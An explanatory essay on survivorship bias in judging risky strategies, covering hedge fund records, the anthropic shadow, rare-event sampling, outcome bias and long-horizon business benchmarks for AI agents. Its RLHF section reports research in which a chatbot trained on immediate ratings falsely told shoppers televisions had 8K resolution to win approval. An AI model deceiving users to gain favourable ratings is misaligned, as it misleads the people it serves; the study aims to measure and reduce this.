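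Even with every failure included, the median risky strategy is worth nothing from the seventh year on.

Records that include the past results of failed strategies may still mislead an evaluator if they omit the final losses. If a strategy gains 20% every year until it fails, and no one reports the year in which it fails, every year on file shows a 20% gain. The evaluator also needs the final loss, or at least the number of strategies that started.

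### Databases without the closed funds

Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment pools. Lo (2001) explains in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* that few databases keep the histories of closed funds, partly for legal reasons and partly because the databases' main users are investors looking for a fund to join. Lo adds that studies of databases that did include closed funds found that survivorship bias could be substantial.

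The size of the survivorship bias depends on how much the missing funds lost. In the example, the surviving risky strategies gain 20% a year and the whole group averages 8%, a gap of 12 percentage points. If the failing strategies had lost 30% in their last year instead of 100%, the group would average 15% and the gap would be 5 points.

Lo also calculates how much selecting the best performer can inflate the apparent skill of a fund that has none. The measure is the Sharpe ratio, a fund's average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. In Lo's model, every fund has a true ratio of zero, so measured ratios differ only by luck. The best of five funds then has an average measured ratio of 1.16, and the best of 30 averages 2.04. The winner's ratio also varies less from sample to sample as the group grows, which makes the false skill look more dependable.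 Publishing only an AI agent's best run on a benchmark is the same kind of selection.

### Selling insurance against a crash

A manager can also produce a good record on purpose. Lo invented a hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners and simulated its trading with actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. Every month the fund sold put options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. These options paid their buyers if the index fell more than about 7% within three months. In effect, the fund sold insurance against market falls and kept the premiums.

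| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Final value of $1 | $27 | $3.67 |

The fund's worst stretch was August and September 1998, when it lost 32%. It had recovered the whole loss by the end of November, and it finished the year up 87%.

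Lo publishes the fund's positions for 1992, so its losses in a crash can be calculated. In its first month, the fund had $10 million and had sold 2,300 contracts, each of which paid $100 for every point by which the index ended below 360. The index stood at 387. A 23% fall, as in the crash of October 1987, would have taken it to 298. The fund had collected $1.1 million in premiums but would have owed about $14.3 million, losing more than all of its capital.

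This record is misleading because its eight years contained no crash of that size, not because anyone removed failures from it. Survivorship selection begins later, once a crash has closed some of these funds and investors see only those that started later or got lucky. Most investors cannot wait long enough to collect the data they would need. Lo calculates that if a rare event has a true yearly probability of 5%, estimating that probability with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475 years of data.

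A fund's holdings don't always reveal the risk either. Lo's second invented fund owns no options. It buys more of a stock when the price falls and sells when the price rises, in amounts that imitate the sale of a put option. Over three weeks of the simulation, one stock fell from $39.88 to $36.88 and the fund raised its holding from about 7,000 shares to 27,000. This would look like ordinary bargain hunting to an investor, especially if the fund did it with 500 stocks at once.

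Selling this kind of insurance can be a legitimate business. Lo points out that companies that reinsure natural disasters take similar risks, but they know the possible losses and hold reserves to match. Kelly and Jiang (2012), in *Tail risk and hedge fund returns*, conclude that their results are consistent with the idea that a significant part of hedge fund returns is payment for selling disaster insurance. Investors who know this can decide whether the payment is high enough, but those who mistake the premiums for evidence of skill will probably invest too much.

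### Imitating skill

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, show how a manager with no skill can imitate almost any record. Their example is a man named Oz, who starts a fund with $100 million and promises to beat one-year government bonds by 10 percentage points. The bonds yield 4%. Oz proceeds as follows:

1. Oz sells 111 bets on an event with a 10% chance of happening within the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. Each bet pays the buyer $1 million if the event happens and costs $100,000, which is its expected payout.
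2. Oz puts the investors' money and the proceeds, about $111 million in all, into the government bonds, so the fund can pay every bet in full.
3. If the event doesn't happen, the fund ends the year with $115.5 million, a gain of 15.5%. If it does, the buyers collect $111 million and the investors are left with $4.5 million.

On average the fund ends the year with about $104 million, roughly what it would have if it held only the bonds. But there is a 59% chance of five years without a crash, in which case investors see gains of 11.2% a year after fees. Oz charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any gain above the bond yield, and can expect to collect more than $19 million in five years. If the fund then closes without a crash, nobody ever finds out that on average its strategy earns roughly the same as the bonds.

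The same method works for any target. Suppose a manager wants to beat a benchmark, such as a bond or a stock index, by a factor of x in one year. The manager sells bets that pay out with probability 1 − 1/x. When the fund has sold as many as it can cover, it either ends the year at x times the benchmark or loses everything. Its average result is x × 1/x = 1, exactly the benchmark. Over T years with target factors x_1 to x_T, Foster and Young prove that a manager without skill can produce the full record with

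probability of success = 1 / (x_1 × x_2 × … × x_T)

The 1,000 risky strategies fit this formula. Each surviving strategy beats the safe one by a factor of 1.2 / 1.08 = 1.11 a year, so an imitator has a 90% chance of succeeding in any one year and a 35% chance over ten years.

| Yearly margin over the benchmark | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91% | 82% | 67% | 55% |
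| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% | 23% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% | 6% |

These percentages are also upper limits, for the same reason as Lundberg's bound for insurers. Without skill, the ratio of a manager's cumulative result to the benchmark's averages 1, so the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. To bring the chance of imitation down to 5%, an investor would have to watch a manager beat the benchmark by 10% a year for 32 years, or by 5% a year for 62.

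Even this standard protects only an investor who picks the manager in advance. If 1,000 imitators start, we can expect about 50 to reach a total of 20 times the benchmark, and an investor who then looks for the best long record will find them. The calculation also assumes that managers sell their bets for no more than the expected payout. If buyers pay extra, as people usually do for insurance, the imitators last longer.

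Foster and Young don't claim that real managers use anything as transparent as Oz's scheme. They cite a 2004 study by Agarwal and Naik, which found that many hedge funds that invest in shares have payoffs like those of a seller of put options, and note that this doesn't prove the managers intend it. A manager who honestly believes in such a strategy harms investors just as much.

### Pay schemes and performance measures

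Oz's contract rewards gains and charges nothing for losses. Delaying the bonus or taking it back after a crash would only partly fix this. After a ten-year delay, someone who imitates the 20% strategy would still have a 35% chance of collecting. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, find that imitators can still capture a sizable share of the fees when investors postpone payment, reclaim bonuses or impose penalties. They prove that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones by their returns alone. Investors also need to see the managers' positions and strategies, and Lo's second fund shows why the positions alone may not be enough.

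Foster and Young note that some performance measures resist manipulation. This is probably because a score can fall far enough to reflect a disaster, whereas a manager can pay back only a limited amount.

*Performance maximization* (2011) finds that the best way to raise alpha, the part of a fund's return that its exposure to a benchmark doesn't explain, is to hold the benchmark and sell options on it, which takes no insight into the market. In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007) show that managers can game popular measures substantially even when trading is expensive. They also show that under certain conditions a manipulation-proof measure exists, and that it resembles the average of a power utility function over the fund's past returns.

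Samuelson's investor Tom has a square-root utility function, which shows why this works. A safe strategy that gains 8% scores √1.08 = 1.04 every year. The risky strategy gains 20% in a good year, scoring √1.2 = 1.10, but has a 10% chance each year of losing everything and scoring zero. Its average score is 0.9 × 1.10 = 0.99, which is lower than the safe strategy's, even though both have the same expected wealth.

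But the protection holds only on average. In 35% of ten-year records the fatal year does not occur, and the risky strategy scores 1.10 every time. If the failed strategies then drop out of the table, every remaining risky strategy ranks above every safe one, as in the ranking by wealth.

Capital Decimation Partners would pass such a test too. If Samuelson's investor Harriet applied her utility function, −1 divided by wealth, to each year's growth, she would consider the fund's eight years as good as a steady gain of 48% a year, compared with 17% for the S&P 500. If the fund lost 90% in a ninth year, the equivalent would be a steady loss of 42% a year, even though an investor who joined at the start would still have 2.7 times their money. A disaster lowers this measure sharply, but only once it is in the data. Someone also has to choose how cautious the utility function should be, which is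 the question of taste that Samuelson and the supporters of growth rates argued about.

### The anthropic shadow

An investor can at least ask how many funds started. People who study asteroid impacts or giant volcanic eruptions have a harder problem, because some catastrophes would have left nobody to study them. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) points out that a huge catastrophe could happen in the future, but people can't find traces of one in their recent past, since it would have prevented them from existing.

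Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, named the effect and put it into a formula. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happens in some past period, and Q the probability that humanity survives it. Then

chance that survivors find a catastrophe in their past = P × Q / (1 − P + P × Q)

overconfidence factor = P / (that chance) = (1 − P + P × Q) / Q

In their example, an eruption has a 50% chance of happening within a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on 50 of them. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or one in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The true probability is one in two, so the overconfidence factor is 5.5.

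The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should put no confidence in risk estimates based on history for events that would certainly have killed everyone. They expect the bias in estimates that rest mainly on traces found on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash. Evidence from elsewhere reduces it. For instance, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, where an explosion would not have harmed humans.

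In 1983 Hut and Rees argued that particle accelerators are very unlikely to set off a disaster that destroys the planet, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for 4.5 billion years with more energy than any accelerator can produce. Ćirković and colleagues reply that observers would find their planet intact no matter how common such disasters were.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to avoid survivorship bias by comparing the Earth's age with that of other planets. If disasters that sterilize planets were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster struck. Because the Earth formed rather late, they conclude with 99.9% confidence that such disasters strike less than once every billion years.

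### The case against correcting for survival

The philosopher Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survivors need no correction. In Thomas's view, the factor of 5.5 does not apply to survivors' problem, which is to estimate the true probability from what they found. The factor compares that probability with what survivors should expect to find if they already know it.

Suppose people know of exactly one eruption in 11 periods, and each eruption had a 90% chance of driving them extinct. They want to know whether the probability of an eruption per period is one in two or one in 11. Someone who worries about the anthropic shadow correctly points out that, among planets that survive 11 periods, exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely under the higher probability. But surviving 11 periods is itself 281 times as likely under the lower one. Together, the evidence favors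 one in 11 by 281 / 3.9, or about 72 to 1. Ignoring the danger of extinction and treating the eruptions like coin tosses gives exactly the same ratio.

Thomas explains the cancellation with a dog that watches someone toss a coin and sometimes barks at heads. If there were ten heads, the chance that the dog stayed silent depends only on that number and on how excitable the dog is, not on whether the coin is biased. Someone who has counted the heads therefore learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. Likewise, people who have counted past eruptions learn nothing more from their own survival about how often eruptions happen. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post, reached the same conclusion, though it described itself as extremely uncertain.

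This reasoning doesn't make the table of surviving funds good evidence of safety. Suppose an investor wonders whether a certain type of fund has a 10% yearly chance of collapse or none. If the investor picked one such fund ten years ago and it is still open, that outcome is 2.9 times as likely if the funds are safe, so it is evidence of safety. But if 1,000 funds started and the investor picks one today from those still open, there would be survivors to pick in either case, so the fund's survival is almost no evidence. Thomas makes the same distinction with people who live to 100 on a Mediterranean diet. They are good evidence for the diet if a researcher chose them when they were young, but almost none if the researcher went looking for centenarians.

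The dispute is therefore about which of these cases humanity resembles. Thomas imagines an observer on Mars who was never in danger and has watched the Earth throughout. She could have seen a fatal eruption and didn't, so she can plainly use the record to estimate the risk. People on Earth know the same history, and the only extra thing they know is that they are the ones on Earth, which is no evidence about volcanoes. They should therefore be able to use the record too. This argument is persuasive, but it relies on a principle about matching beliefs to known probabilities, which Thomas expects some philosophers to reject when the number of observers depends on chance.

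If Thomas is right, Tegmark and Bostrom didn't need to use the ages of planets. At 95% confidence, their method gives an average time between sterilizing disasters of at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas instead uses the 13.7 billion years that have passed without one in this region of space, and gets at least 4.5 billion.

In *A Pin and a Balloon*, written before Thomas's paper, Turchin (2022) defends the anthropic shadow but thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years. Turchin worries more that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off. This worry depends on the disputed correction for the anthropic shadow, because without that correction a long quiet period is evidence that the danger is low.

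Thomas grants that a record with no catastrophes probably leads to an underestimate of their frequency, since the observed frequency is zero and the true one can't be lower. The same problem arises when estimating the chance of heads from a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row, even though nobody's existence depends on how the coin lands.

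## How people judge a run before its consequences arrive

An investor who sees only the surviving funds is missing part of the record. People also misjudge unfiltered records, because they look at only a few cases and think better of a decision when luck made it turn out well. These errors affect AI systems too, since developers train many of them on ratings that people give before anyone knows the consequences.

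### Rare losses in a small sample

A doctor and a parent can disagree about a vaccine even if they have the same statistics. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues) gives the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. A parent learns of the risk by reading that figure, but a doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen such a seizure, and may therefore worry less.

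In an experiment published in 2004, 100 students in Haifa chose between gambles. Half of them read the odds. The other half saw two buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes for free before making one choice for real money. The table shows how many students chose the gamble over a certain result in four of the six problems, with 25 students from each half answering each problem.

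| Gamble | Certain alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after drawing samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |

Drawing samples made the students act as if the rare outcome mattered less, whether it was good or bad. They were more likely to accept the risk of a rare large loss and to pass up the chance of a rare large win. Over all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

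The stakes were tiny. A point was worth two cents, so the largest loss was 64 cents, and nobody risked anything like ruin.

Most students stopped drawing early. The median was 15 draws per problem, or about seven per button. Seven draws have a 48% chance of missing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time, and a 93% chance of missing a 1% hazard like that of the delivery robot's direct route.

Larger samples have the same problem to a lesser degree. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss, they see two losses each on average, but 392 of them see one or none, while 323 see three or more. More people underestimate the risk than overestimate it, even though the average of all their estimates is correct.

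### What people saw and how they weighed it

Students who drew samples may have chosen differently because they never saw the rare outcome, or because they saw it and gave it too little weight. More draws would help in the first case but might not in the second.

Twenty-five students drew samples in the problem with the rare loss of 32. Twelve of them saw the loss less often than its true odds predict, and all 12 chose the gamble. The other 13 saw it at least as often as predicted, and six of them (46%) chose the gamble, fairly close to the 36% of students who gambled after reading the odds. Limited sampling therefore explains much of the difference in this problem, and 13 people are too few to show whether an error in weighing explains the rest.

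*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) combined 80 datasets with more than 6,000 participants and 70,000 choices. People who drew samples gave rare outcomes less weight than people who read the odds, but the average difference was only 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when one option was certain and almost disappeared when both were risky. With a certain option available, the difference also grew as the outcome became rarer. This makes it a particular concern when people compare a safe policy with one that rarely fails.

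Limited sampling was the largest cause. In 36% of the trials where people chose when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that sampling error accounted for the difference, according to *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013).

Sampling error probably doesn't account for the whole difference between choices made from experience and choices made from a description. Wulff and colleagues still found a difference in 3,681 trials where the frequencies people had seen were within a tenth of the true odds. Other researchers described one person's draws to a second person, so that both had the same information. In two such studies, the differences were about 5 and 10 points. This method may hide part of an error in how people weigh rare outcomes, because if the first person never drew the rare outcome,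 the second faces a trivial choice, such as three points for certain against nothing for certain.

People may weigh recent outcomes too heavily. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices and the first half 59%. A rare loss is seldom among the latest outcomes, so it would lose influence even in a long sample, much as old wrecks drop out of a learning agent's store of experience. But the evidence is mixed. Of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten found that recent outcomes counted more, nine found no such effect and two found the opposite.

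### Judging a decision by its result

People who know the odds can still misjudge a decision after learning how it turned out, an error called outcome bias. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked 20 people to rate decisions such as a doctor's choice to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision higher when the patient lived than when the patient died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions.

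Twenty people is a small sample, and each of them rated both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered repeat of the experiment with 692 people recruited online. The bias appeared again, even though different participants saw different outcomes and so could not compare the versions.

Participants already knew that the heart operation's risk was 8%, so they could learn nothing about the risk from the result. Someone who rates an AI agent usually doesn't know the hazard, so the result is some evidence of how good the agent's decisions were. Suppose a rater thinks a robot's hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% per trip. Ten trips without a wreck favor the lower hazard by only 1.09 to 1, while a wreck within ten trips favors the higher one by 9.6 to 1. The rater should therefore think much worse of the robot's route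 after a wreck, but hardly any better of it after a short run without one.

### Lucky escapes

A near miss, in which only luck prevents a failure, should be a warning because it reveals a danger without the full harm of a disaster. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed.

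In further studies, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley attribute this to participants feeling safer after a near miss, without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, asking raters to estimate that probability would not reveal that they felt safer.

A near miss can make people bolder or more cautious. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) distinguish two kinds of near miss. A disaster that could have happened but didn't can make a system seem resilient and encourage risk, while one that almost happened can make it seem vulnerable and encourage caution.

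The studies that found more risk-taking used hypothetical stories. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) used real money and a roulette wheel with 18 fields, one of which cost an uninsured player 18 units. The 160 participants stated prices for insurance over 18 rounds, and a near miss was a spin that stopped next to the losing field. When participants priced the insurance without competing, near misses had no significant effect. In a market with other bidders, buyers offered about a quarter of a unit more after a near miss for insurance with a fair price of one unit, so they became slightly more cautious.

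This is weak evidence against the earlier studies. Participants knew the odds exactly, so a near miss on the wheel gave them no reason to change their minds, and each saw only about two. A near miss in a mission or an agent's run, by contrast, can reveal an unknown hazard. Suppose the delivery robot skids on 5% of its direct trips and one skid in five ends in a wreck, so the chance of a wreck is still 1% per trip. Among robots that complete 22 such trips, about 60% have skidded at least once. A rater who counts only completed deliveries gives all of these robots a perfect record and ignores the best available sign of danger.

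### The hot stove effect

Experience can also make people too cautious. In 2001 Jerker Denrell and James March described the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on a stove lid again, even a cold one. People who have bad luck with a good option stop choosing it, so they never find out that it was good. They do eventually discover that an option is bad if early good luck keeps them choosing it.

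The gambler's ruin formula shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a person repeatedly stakes one unit on the even-odds bet with a 60% chance of winning, and quits as soon as they are behind overall. The chance that they quit after the first bet is 40%, and the chance that they ever quit is 0.4/0.6, or two in three. Each bet gains 0.2 units on average, but everyone who quits does so with a net loss. If people had to make 25 bets before deciding whether to quit, only 15% would be behind when they decided.

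The effect arises when people learn about an option only by choosing it. The students in Haifa could draw samples for free, so they could easily draw again after an unlucky one. In other experiments that Wulff and colleagues describe, every draw counts toward a person's earnings, which gives people a reason to avoid an option that has started badly. In a third design, people also see what the rejected option would have paid, so they can correct a false first impression without taking the risk again.

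The hot stove effect and the neglect of rare losses can occur in the same group. If 1,000 owners each try the direct route for ten trips, their opinions of it will depend mainly on luck. About 96 will lose a robot and may never use the route again, while the other 904 will see nothing wrong with it.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the chatbot to produce more of the kind they prefer. Raters usually respond right after the conversation, so if the chatbot gave advice, they have to predict how well it will work. The chatbot's own words influence that prediction, so training can reward the chatbot for making people optimistic instead of helping them.

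Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with chatbots that advised shoppers, restaurant customers and students choosing online courses. In the shop, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the shopper could not. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution, for example. The researchers scored the result as follows:

- −1 if the shopper bought a product without the required feature.
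- 0 if the shopper bought nothing.
- The lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, if the shopper bought a suitable one.

The researchers trained two fairly small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the shopper and rater and supplied 11,000 comparisons for each task. In one version it rated the chatbot right after the conversation, and in the other it was first shown how the purchase had turned out.

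With one common training method, Llama-2-7B trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its average score for the purchases was −0.71, which means at least 71% of shoppers bought a product without the feature they needed. When the model was trained on hindsight ratings, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the purchases scored 0.18. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained on hindsight ratings correctly told the shopper that none of the televisions did.

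Liang and colleagues then tested both versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who each received a shopping requirement, questioned a chatbot and made a decision. They rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the product they had bought met the requirement.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | Purchase score | Buyers who returned the product |
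|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first column does not show that one chatbot was much worse than the other. Collecting more immediate ratings would not have helped, because the raters had been misled. They were in a worse position than the students in Haifa, because training shapes a chatbot to win its raters' approval, whereas nothing had shaped the gambles to appeal to the students.

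In training, a language model simulated hindsight by predicting what happened after the purchase. It did not see the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot could not improve the prediction by being persuasive. Even a weak simulator helped. When Llama-2-7B predicted the outcomes itself, the purchases still scored 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator.

People who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. If a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase, they would not have found out, just as the gamblers who gave up never learned that the bet was favorable.

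### When the simulated future is too short

A shopper finds out whether a television has 8K resolution soon after buying it. For a policy that fails after months or years, the simulation has to continue that long. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping after N steps. If γ is the discount factor, the error in the difference between two policies' values is at most

γ^(N + 1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

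With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible discounted total is about 100. The error is at most 36 after 100 steps and 0.65 after 500, but this limit shrinks quickly only because distant losses hardly count. With a discount factor of 0.999, the largest total is about 1,000 and the error can still be as large as 606 after 500 steps. Without discounting, the error has no limit, however many steps have passed.

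A simulation can mislead most raters even when it is long enough for the safe route to have the higher expected total. Suppose each rater sees one simulated future for each of the robot's routes and prefers the one with more points. Over 23 trips, the safe route is ahead on average, but 81% of raters would prefer the direct route. The majority, like the median, switches to the safe route only at 77 trips. The raters' answers record which future was better but not by how much, so an answer from someone who saw an early wreck counts no more than one from someone who saw a small gain.

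Showing each rater many futures, or stating the probability of a wreck, would reduce this problem, but both require a simulator that includes the hazard. In the shopping task, a table listed every product's features, so the simulator could look up whether a purchase was suitable. If a simulator leaves out a fault that destroys robots after 500 trips, that fault will never appear in the futures it produces, however long the simulation runs. Keeping the simulator separate from the robot stops the robot from influencing the prediction, but training would still favor a route that is safe only in the simulator.

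## What long business and trading simulations show about AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have let AI agents run simulated companies for months or years of simulated time, long enough for an early mistake to cause a bankruptcy much later. In these tests, a language model reads reports on the business, uses software tools to order stock, set prices or raise money, and then advances the simulated date.

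### How the simulations treat a bankruptcy

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives agents $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. Later tests use larger businesses. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a supermarket, and *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes them finance chiefs of a company that lends to consumers. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs up to four online stores. In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), eight companies compete in one market.

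| Test | Full length | What ends a run early | What a failed run scores | What the ranking uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backlund and Petersson, vending machine | 2,000 messages | Ten days in a row without paying the fee | The money and stock left | Mean of five runs |
| Zhang and colleagues, supermarket | 180 days | Ten days in a row with negative funds | The net worth left | Longest-surviving run |
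| Han and colleagues, lender | 132 months | Cash below zero | Zero | Mean, usually of five runs |
| Fan and colleagues, online stores | 365 days | Ten mornings in a row with an overdrawn account | The money left, minus any overdraft | Mean of five runs |
| Yan and colleagues, competing companies | 500 days | Negative cash | The cash and stock left, minus the starting value | Mean of 24 runs |

All five tests penalize bankruptcy, because a failed company loses its money and earns nothing more, but the size of the penalty varies. A lender that fails scores zero however much it owes, while a bankrupt online store typically loses its starting money and little else.

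The vending machine test makes it hardest for an idle business to fail. The starting $500 covers the daily fee for 250 days, and the longest-lasting model reached only day 222. An agent that stopped selling could therefore keep most of its money until its messages ran out. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from late 2024, stopped making sales after eight days on average, yet its mean score was still $373. Because the limit is on messages, an agent that sends more of them per day gets a shorter run. Similarly, the delivery robots covered different numbers of trips in the same number of steps.

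### What a shorter test would have missed

The lender starts with $15 million in cash. Every run follows the same economic history, taken from real data, but the lender's margins and customer growth vary at random. Each month the agent can close the books to get accurate figures, ask for new money, or do nothing. New money takes one to six months to arrive, so the agent has to ask before the lender needs it.

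Han and colleagues report that only 16% of runs lasted the full 132 months. That figure appears to leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the 11 models. The other ten had five runs each, and 8 of those 50 runs survived, which is exactly 16%. Gemini's survival rate of 50% is impossible with five runs, and its averages fit two runs, one that lasted to the end and one that failed around month 61. Including them gives 9 survivors in 52 runs, or 17%. The 26% in the average row of the results table includes the human experts as a twelfth model.

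Average survival times suggest that the companies failed in two waves, though Han and colleagues report that most failures came around months 40 to 60, when economic conditions turned bad. Of the two failures described in detail, one company ran out of cash shortly after month 33 and the other in month 59. If every failed run had ended near one of these times, the mean and spread of each model's survival times would closely match the published figures. About 19 of the 52 companies would then have failed by month 36, and another 24 around month 60.

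This is a reconstruction from averages, not a count of individual runs. If it is right, about 63% of the companies would have survived a 36-month test, and more than half of the eventual failures would have come after it ended. A 24-month test would probably have shown no failures.

After two years, even an agent that did almost nothing looked successful. In the run that failed in month 59, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 managed the company. The company's cash peaked at $40.3 million in month 24, fell to $1.9 million in month 34, recovered to $15 million by month 52 and then ran out. An evaluator who checked only whether the company had survived to month 36 would have passed it, but its lowest balance would have shown how close it had come to failing.

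The agent itself stopped monitoring the company's finances. GPT-5.4 took no action in 99% of months across its five runs. In month 58 of this run, it noted that cash was healthy at $6.3 million, but that was the previous month's balance, and the company had $550,000 left.

Checking often was not enough to prevent failure either. In the run that failed after month 33, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B repeatedly forecast the company's cash flow but asked investors for money only when $261,000 remained. Even if they agreed, the money might take six months to arrive. Like the car going too fast to stop, the company was probably beyond saving before its cash ran out.

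Two finance professionals played the same simulation, and both kept the company solvent to the end. They built up more than $150 million in cash within the first 20 months. A survival rate measured at month 36 would have scored them the same as the companies that were about to fail, even though their cash balances would have shown the difference.

In the supermarket test, some models lasted about as long as a store that sold nothing would have. The store starts with 30,000 in cash and pays 600 a day in rent, so without sales it would run out of money after 50 days, and the test would end ten days later, on about day 60. Of the seven models, Grok 4.3 lasted 58 days, GLM-5.1 lasted 60, and two others lasted 71 and 73. All seven would have survived a 50-day test.

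A short test can also exaggerate an agent's success even if the agent never goes bankrupt. In Alpha Arena, a trading contest between language models in October and November 2025, two models had more than doubled their money by 27 October but finished with small gains. An account that falls from twice its starting value to 10% above it has lost 45% of its money. If the contest had ended on 27 October, both models would have looked like exceptional traders. A live market can't be rerun, so one contest can't separate their skill from luck.

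### Early bankruptcies behind a high average

Fan and colleagues ran each of 18 models through a simulated year five times. Every run started with ¥100,000, and the score was the total money at the end of the year. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came third with a mean of ¥702,000, although it went bankrupt in two of its five runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 came fourth with a mean of ¥498,000 and no bankruptcies.

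A longer test would not have changed this, because both of GPT-5.5's bankruptcies came on day 17. An agent pays for stock immediately, but the money from a sale stays on hold for nine days after shipping, and the agent then has to withdraw it. Sales money did not become available before day 15 in any run. In the two failed runs, GPT-5.5 had overdrawn its account by about the end of the first week and ended more than ¥10,000 in debt.

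The other three runs must have averaged about ¥1.18 million to produce the published mean. The means and standard deviations also limit what the medians and geometric means could be, although they do not give every run's result.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean final money | ¥702,000 | ¥498,000 | GPT-5.5 |
| Median final money | ¥0.8 million to ¥1 million | At most ¥0.67 million | GPT-5.5 |
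| Geometric mean, counting a bankrupt run as ¥1,000 | About ¥69,000 | At least ¥400,000 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Largest fall as a share of peak money, averaged over runs | 59% | 13% | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Worst run | −¥10,516 | At least ¥80,000 | Claude Opus 4.8 |

The median doesn't help, because fewer than half of GPT-5.5's runs failed, and it might even move the model up to second place. The geometric mean, which follows the growth rate, reverses the order. But it is undefined for negative totals, so someone first has to assign a value to bankrupt runs. Raising that value from ¥1,000 to ¥10,000 increases GPT-5.5's geometric mean to about ¥172,000, still well below Claude Opus 4.8's.

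GPT-5.5 has a higher mean than Claude Opus 4.8 because a successful run gains about ¥1.08 million and a bankruptcy loses only about ¥110,000. At those amounts, an agent that went bankrupt nine times in ten would still do better on average than leaving the ¥100,000 in the bank. An evaluator would have to deduct another ¥510,000 for each bankruptcy, about five times the starting money, to bring GPT-5.5's mean down to Claude Opus 4.8's. An owner with hundreds of separate stores might reasonably accept GPT-5.5's results, but someone with only one store would risk losing everything within three weeks.

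The order in which an evaluator averages can affect a model's rank too. Fan and colleagues also rank models by profit per tool call, dividing a model's mean profit by its mean number of calls, and GPT-5.5 comes fourth. If they had calculated the ratio for each run and then averaged the five ratios, it would have come 17th. Its bankrupt runs lost about ¥500 per call, and they would have counted as much as the other runs despite using few calls.

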